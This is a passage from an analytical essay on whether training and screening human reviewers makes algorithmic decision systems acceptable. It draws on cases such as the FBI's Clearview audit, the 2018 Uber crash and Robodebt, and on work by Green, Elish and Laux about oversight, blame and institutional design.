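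If the vendor refuses, the deployer can measure some errors itself. The benefits agency could pick 200 flags at random and investigate each one fully. If 146 turned out to be wrong, it would estimate an error rate of 73%, with a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 79%. At two hours a file, this would take 400 hours, much less than a year's training for 300 reviewers. It would show how often the model's flags are wrong, but not how much fraud the model misses. Measuring missed fraud would take a far larger sample of unflagged claims.

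Outside tests can help too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested face recognition algorithms since 2018 and found that differences in performance between demographic groups depend on the algorithm and image quality. A police force could use such results to teach reviewers which matches to doubt more, provided its photographs resemble those in the tests. The Royal Commission likewise recommended that the Australian government make the business rules and algorithms behind its automated decisions available to independent experts.

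A vendor's course cannot replace this information. The Marshals Service uses Clearview AI's training, in which the company runs example searches and discusses the results with staff. This is useful practice, but a vendor has little reason to choose examples that make its product look unreliable. The deployer should add cases in which its own staff accepted a wrong match.

### Small organisations

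Some tasks take the same amount of time however many reviewers there are. If several experienced people need a total of 120 hours to build and agree on a 30-file test, this comes to 24 minutes per reviewer in an agency with 300 and 60 hours per reviewer in a firm with two. A small firm may not have several experienced people. Its only reviewer may also be the manager who bought the system, and overriding it often would mean admitting that the purchase was a mistake.

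EU lawmakers weakened the AI literacy duty partly with smaller firms in mind, but a wrongly rejected job applicant suffers as much harm from a small firm as from a large one. Besides sharing test files, several small firms could share one experienced reviewer. A firm with 20 applicants for a job can also have someone read every application, which may take less time than learning to check the software.

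### Training as a record for auditors

Training records are easier to produce than good reviewers, and people who approve a system may accept the records instead. In February 2022, FBI officials asked the bureau's AI Ethics Council to review one unit's use of Clearview AI. Their paperwork stated that the unit's staff had to take training. The council found the use ethical partly for this reason, and the FBI's privacy unit approved a review containing the same statement. GAO found that the FBI had not required the training and had told the staff only that it was a best practice.

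A council can give its approval by mistake even if nobody has lied. The officials who want approval also fill in the questionnaire, and those who read it never meet the reviewers. After approval, correcting the mistake would only create more work for everyone involved. Even GAO closed its recommendation on FBI training once the bureau had adopted a policy, although a policy does not show how many staff have followed it.

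Accurate training records can also give false comfort. If a manager can satisfy an auditor with a list of names and dates, the manager will tend to choose the course that is easiest to complete. TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, told Andrews that it emphasises AI literacy so that human monitoring doesn't become an item to check off a list. That is a sensible aim, but an auditor still needs a way to tell whether a company has achieved it.

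Auditors should therefore ask for figures that are harder to produce without good review: how reviewers scored on planted cases, how many minutes they had for each file, and how often managers reversed their overrides. They should also ask who used the system and when each person was trained. GAO found the gap at the FBI by comparing a list of users with a list of people who had taken the course. The council could have made the same comparison before it gave its approval.

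## The argument for relying on trained reviewers, and the objections

An auditor who accepts a training record as proof of good review is relying on an argument, usually an unstated one, about what trained reviewers can do:

1. The system makes errors that a person could detect.
2. Reviewers miss many of these errors because they lack awareness or ability.
3. Training and screening can supply what they lack.
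4. Reviewers are free to act on what they notice.
5. So a deployer that trains and screens its reviewers well has made the system acceptable to use.

The second premise is hard to deny. The third is partly true, since some training has improved discernment while other training has only made people more suspicious. The first and fourth premises are more doubtful, and so is the step to the conclusion.

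### The case in its favour

Reviewers can catch errors that no designer foresaw, which automatic checks cannot do because developers write them only for faults that someone has imagined. If a city renames some of its streets, thousands of claimants may seem to have moved house in the same week, and the model may flag them all. An officer who lives there will probably recognise the cause by the second file and can tell the developers. Call staff in Allegheny County similarly overrode many of the labels that a software fault had produced.

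People also have a claim to an answer from a human. Green (2022), the argument's main critic, takes this claim seriously in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, but he thinks individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context, because software applies fixed rules and cannot adapt them to unusual circumstances. He also cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm.

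Defenders can add that reviewers don't need to be perfect. In the benefits example, an agency without officers would refuse all 490 honest claimants whom the model wrongly flags. A good selection test might produce officers who overturn 66% of those flags, which would protect 323 of these claimants and leave 167 wrongly refused. Anyone who wants to remove the officers has to explain how the agency would protect those 323 people without them.

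### When the system is better than the reviewer

Bainbridge objects that people can't reliably check a machine that outperforms them. Green applies this objection to the algorithms governments use, and adds that judging a prediction is harder than making one. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a reviewer who has to correct an output must be as capable as the machine, whereas one who can stop the process only has to recognise an error. Each view is plausible for some errors. Anyone can see that a claimant's birth year of 1875 is a typing mistake, but few people can tell whether a risk score of 0.7 should have been 0.6.

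Consider a system that gets 95% of yes-or-no decisions right and a reviewer who would get 80% right alone. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree in 23% of cases, and the system will be right in 19 of every 23 disagreements. A reviewer who always insists on her own view will reduce the final accuracy to 80%. To improve on the system, she has to recognise the four disagreements in 23 where she is right, which usually requires a fact the system didn't have.

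The measures used to test training also show when review is worthwhile. As before, e is the share of outputs that are wrong, and H and F are the shares of wrong and right ones that the reviewer rejects. If rejecting a wrong output leads to the right decision, review raises accuracy when e × H > (1 − e) × F, or:

e > F / (F + H)

A reviewer who caught errors and rejected correct outputs at the same rates as the French pupils after their workshop (H = 48.5%, F = 25.6%) would improve a system's accuracy only if the system was wrong more than about 35% of the time. If accepting an error did three times as much harm as rejecting a correct output, the reviewer would reduce total harm once the system was wrong more than 15% of the time. A fraud-flagging system whose flags are wrong 73% of the time is well above both thresholds. But if a system is wrong only 1% of the time, a reviewer who catches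 80% of its errors must reject fewer than about 0.8% of its correct outputs to improve accuracy. As systems get better, a course that makes reviewers more suspicious becomes more likely to do harm.

Recent research supports this caution. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues predicted that people would add less to language models as the models improved. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, most professionals would have earned more by always following the AI, though that wouldn't have made a discriminatory AI's recommendations right. The first premise is therefore most plausible where reviewers can get information that the system doesn't have.

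### Whether reviewers are free to act

Green observes that people already make the final decision in most high-stakes uses of algorithms by governments. Their formal freedom to override the algorithm may have little effect if they lack time, or if managers punish overrides, as they did in Robodebt. They can also receive instructions that nobody could follow.

In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges at sentencing to consider COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. It required them to use their own discretion and not let the score determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the score can't improve sentencing unless it changes some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it can't change any.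 Training can't teach judges to improve their sentences with the score without letting it change any of them.

Reviewers who are free to override an algorithm can also introduce errors. Green cites evidence from several parts of the United States that judges often reject an algorithm's advice to release a defendant before trial, which has raised detention rates. Judges also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. So the fourth premise supports the argument only if reviewers have the right intentions, which are the hardest thing to teach or screen for.

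### Review as cover for a bad system

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, others stress that officials may depart from its advice, and others require "meaningful" human input. He concluded that all three approaches assume people can judge when an algorithm is wrong, and that most research shows they are bad at it. He accepts that better training and design could help somewhat, but doubts that they could solve the problem.

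His second objection, which would apply even if they did, is that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems, because a promise that someone will check the outputs reassures people who would otherwise oppose the system. An agency can then both praise the algorithm and play down its influence. Austria's public employment service did this with an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers receive. It advertised the algorithm's objectivity and precision but told critics it was only a "second opinion".

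According to this objection, the conclusion does not follow from the four premises, because all four could be true and the system still be unacceptable. Reviewers could correct every mistake in a surveillance system and still leave people under surveillance that they have good reason to reject. Green warns that better review would make such a system harder to oppose.

Green goes too far, however, when he says that an agency should improve or abandon any algorithm that needs many overrides. Only 27% of the flags in the benefits example are right, so nobody should let the model refuse claims. But the 670 flagged claims include 180 fraudulent ones, and officers would find only about 13 if they checked 670 claims at random. An agency could reasonably use the model to choose which claims to check, provided that a flag doesn't lead officers to refuse honest people they would otherwise have paid.

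Green calls for evidence on this kind of question before an agency starts using a system. Under this proposal, the agency would also have to justify the system in writing beforehand. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how far it can be trusted and how much discretion the decision requires.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
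|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm involved as far as rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm involved as far as rigorous research shows a benefit |

Where people and an algorithm would work together, the agency would have to show that people can oversee the algorithm and that decisions improve. Green suggests laboratory experiments with lay people, then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the system is in use. The agency would publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required similar approval from its city council for surveillance technology since 2018.

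A benefits agency could meet the demand for evidence by giving the same settled files to three groups: officers without the model's flags, officers with them, and trained officers with them. If the third group did no better than the first, the agency would have no evidence that its model and training together improve decisions. Such a trial would suit a deployer that believes in its training programme. It would probably overstate how well officers perform, because they would know they were being watched, so later monitoring matters too. Public approval is a weaker protection for benefit claimants, who are seldom a majority and may be unpopular with everyone else.

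### The reviewer as a moral crumple zone

Relying on reviewers also affects who gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes cases in which people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator had limited control over. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

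One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers reported human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

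Green describes something similar in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after an incorrect face recognition match. The three companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the investigators, who had done poor work but hadn't chosen the system. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The 2018 Uber crash is a harder case because the safety driver had been both screened and trained. The US National Transportation Safety Board's official investigation, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the programme. Uber accepted only applicants with enough driving experience and few traffic violations. Training lasted at least three weeks and included a course on which motorised dummies simulated pedestrians stepping into the road. Trainees had to pass written and driving tests,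 and then satisfy a mentor on public roads. The driver had completed the crash route 73 times in autonomous mode since her training, and had received a reward for her performance in late 2017.

The investigators ruled out the driver's experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

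But Uber had removed most of the protection against an inattentive driver. About five months earlier, it had stopped putting a second operator in each car. It had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, partly to avoid radar interference, and its own software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, those checks caught 18 drivers breaking the rule on phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at this driver's recordings.

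Elish reports that news coverage soon focused on the driver. The local police chief suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. A year later, prosecutors said they did not plan to charge the company. The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and said Uber's poor safety culture was one reason for several contributing factors. Its chairman called the crash "the last link of a long chain" of the company's decisions, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

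The driver was partly to blame, since she could have prevented the death by doing her job. But blaming her alone would ignore people who had more control over whether one person's lapse would be fatal. Uber had evidence from 18 other drivers that trained people look at their phones, and it still relied on a single driver in each car.

### Whether a certificate adds to the blame

Neither Elish nor Green tested whether a training certificate makes people blame a reviewer more. It plausibly would, because an officer who confirms a wrong flag after training can no longer say that nobody explained what a flag meant. She has signed a form stating that she knows, so her mistake looks like carelessness. She also seems to satisfy the tracing condition, which requires someone to understand both the system and their responsibility for its effects.

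Elish describes a comparable effect in aviation. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over in an emergency, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly. If it hands over on time and the plane crashes, the equipment has worked as specified and only the pilot seems to have failed. A deployer with a certified system and certified reviewers could similarly overlook that it may have given them too many files.

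Understanding is only one of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective review, and a certificate can't show that the reviewer had the power to act on what she understood. If an officer has learned to phone employers but gets five minutes per file, her certificate proves that she knew about a check she had no time to make. The agency could avoid this problem by certifying reviewers for stated working conditions, such as "up to 15 files a day, with access to employers' records". If a manager then assigned 90 files a day, the certificate would be evidence against the agency instead of the officer.

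Sometimes the manufacturer is blamed instead of the operator. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. Its technicians couldn't have known that it had malfunctioned, and by the time the public heard of the accidents, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer after months of inquiries. Reviewers would have a similar defence if the deployer recorded what was on their screens and how long they had for each file.

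### Designing for reviewers who fail

Johann Laux, who studies AI regulation, proposes an alternative. He assumes that reviewers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives, and asks what institutions should surround them. His approach, which he calls "institutionalised distrust", draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, for example through fixed terms of office and independent courts.

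Laux distinguishes people who can influence a decision before it is made, such as the benefits officer, from those who can only correct it afterwards, such as an auditor or appeals body. He suggests six principles, applied here to the benefits agency.

| Principle | In the benefits agency | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Publish reasons for using the model and evidence that officers can review its flags | People may disagree about what counts as a fair result |
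| Periodical mandates | Change the outside auditors every few years | New auditors know less about the system |
| Collective decisions | Have three officers judge disputed refusals | Groups can polarise or amplify one member's mistake |
| Limited competence of institutions | Prevent any one audit body from controlling all the oversight | A rival body may have less expertise |
| Justiciability and accountability | Let claimants challenge a poor review before an independent body | Claimants need to know how the review was done |
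| Transparency | Publish how many planted errors officers catch | Lay people have to be able to understand the figures |

Uber's changes after the crash are an example of designing for failure. The company put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera system to alert the second operator if the driver looks away for several seconds. A supervisor also receives a report. Uber expanded its training too, but it no longer relies on every trained driver staying attentive.

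Laux's proposal is a theoretical framework, written mainly for public bodies, and he reports no trial of it. He expects all six principles to improve incentives where they apply, but is less sure that they would improve competence, which regular changes of auditor could reduce. He also raises the possibility of making reviewers legally liable for negligence. If a deployer can still decide how much time reviewers get, liability could strengthen the moral crumple zone by giving injured people an easy defendant with little power.

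Defenders of training can reply that these institutions need competent people too. Laux accepts this and says someone who audits a hospital's AI for bias may need advanced statistics more than a full medical education. An appeals officer who misreads a risk score will repeat the first officer's mistake, and a city council can't judge an agency's evidence if nobody on it understands the trial. Green's and Laux's proposals therefore shift some of the need for training to other people, though they have advantages, since an auditor can spend hours on a file and compare thousands of cases.

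Appeals also can't help everyone. Suppose half the people who are wrongly refused appeal, and the appeals body corrects 80% of those decisions. If officers overturn 66% of the 490 wrong flags, 167 honest claimants are refused at first and 100 are still refused after appeals. If officers overturn only 30%, 343 are refused at first and 206 after appeals. A claimant who doesn't know she can appeal, or is too ill or frightened to try, depends on the officer who reviews her case.
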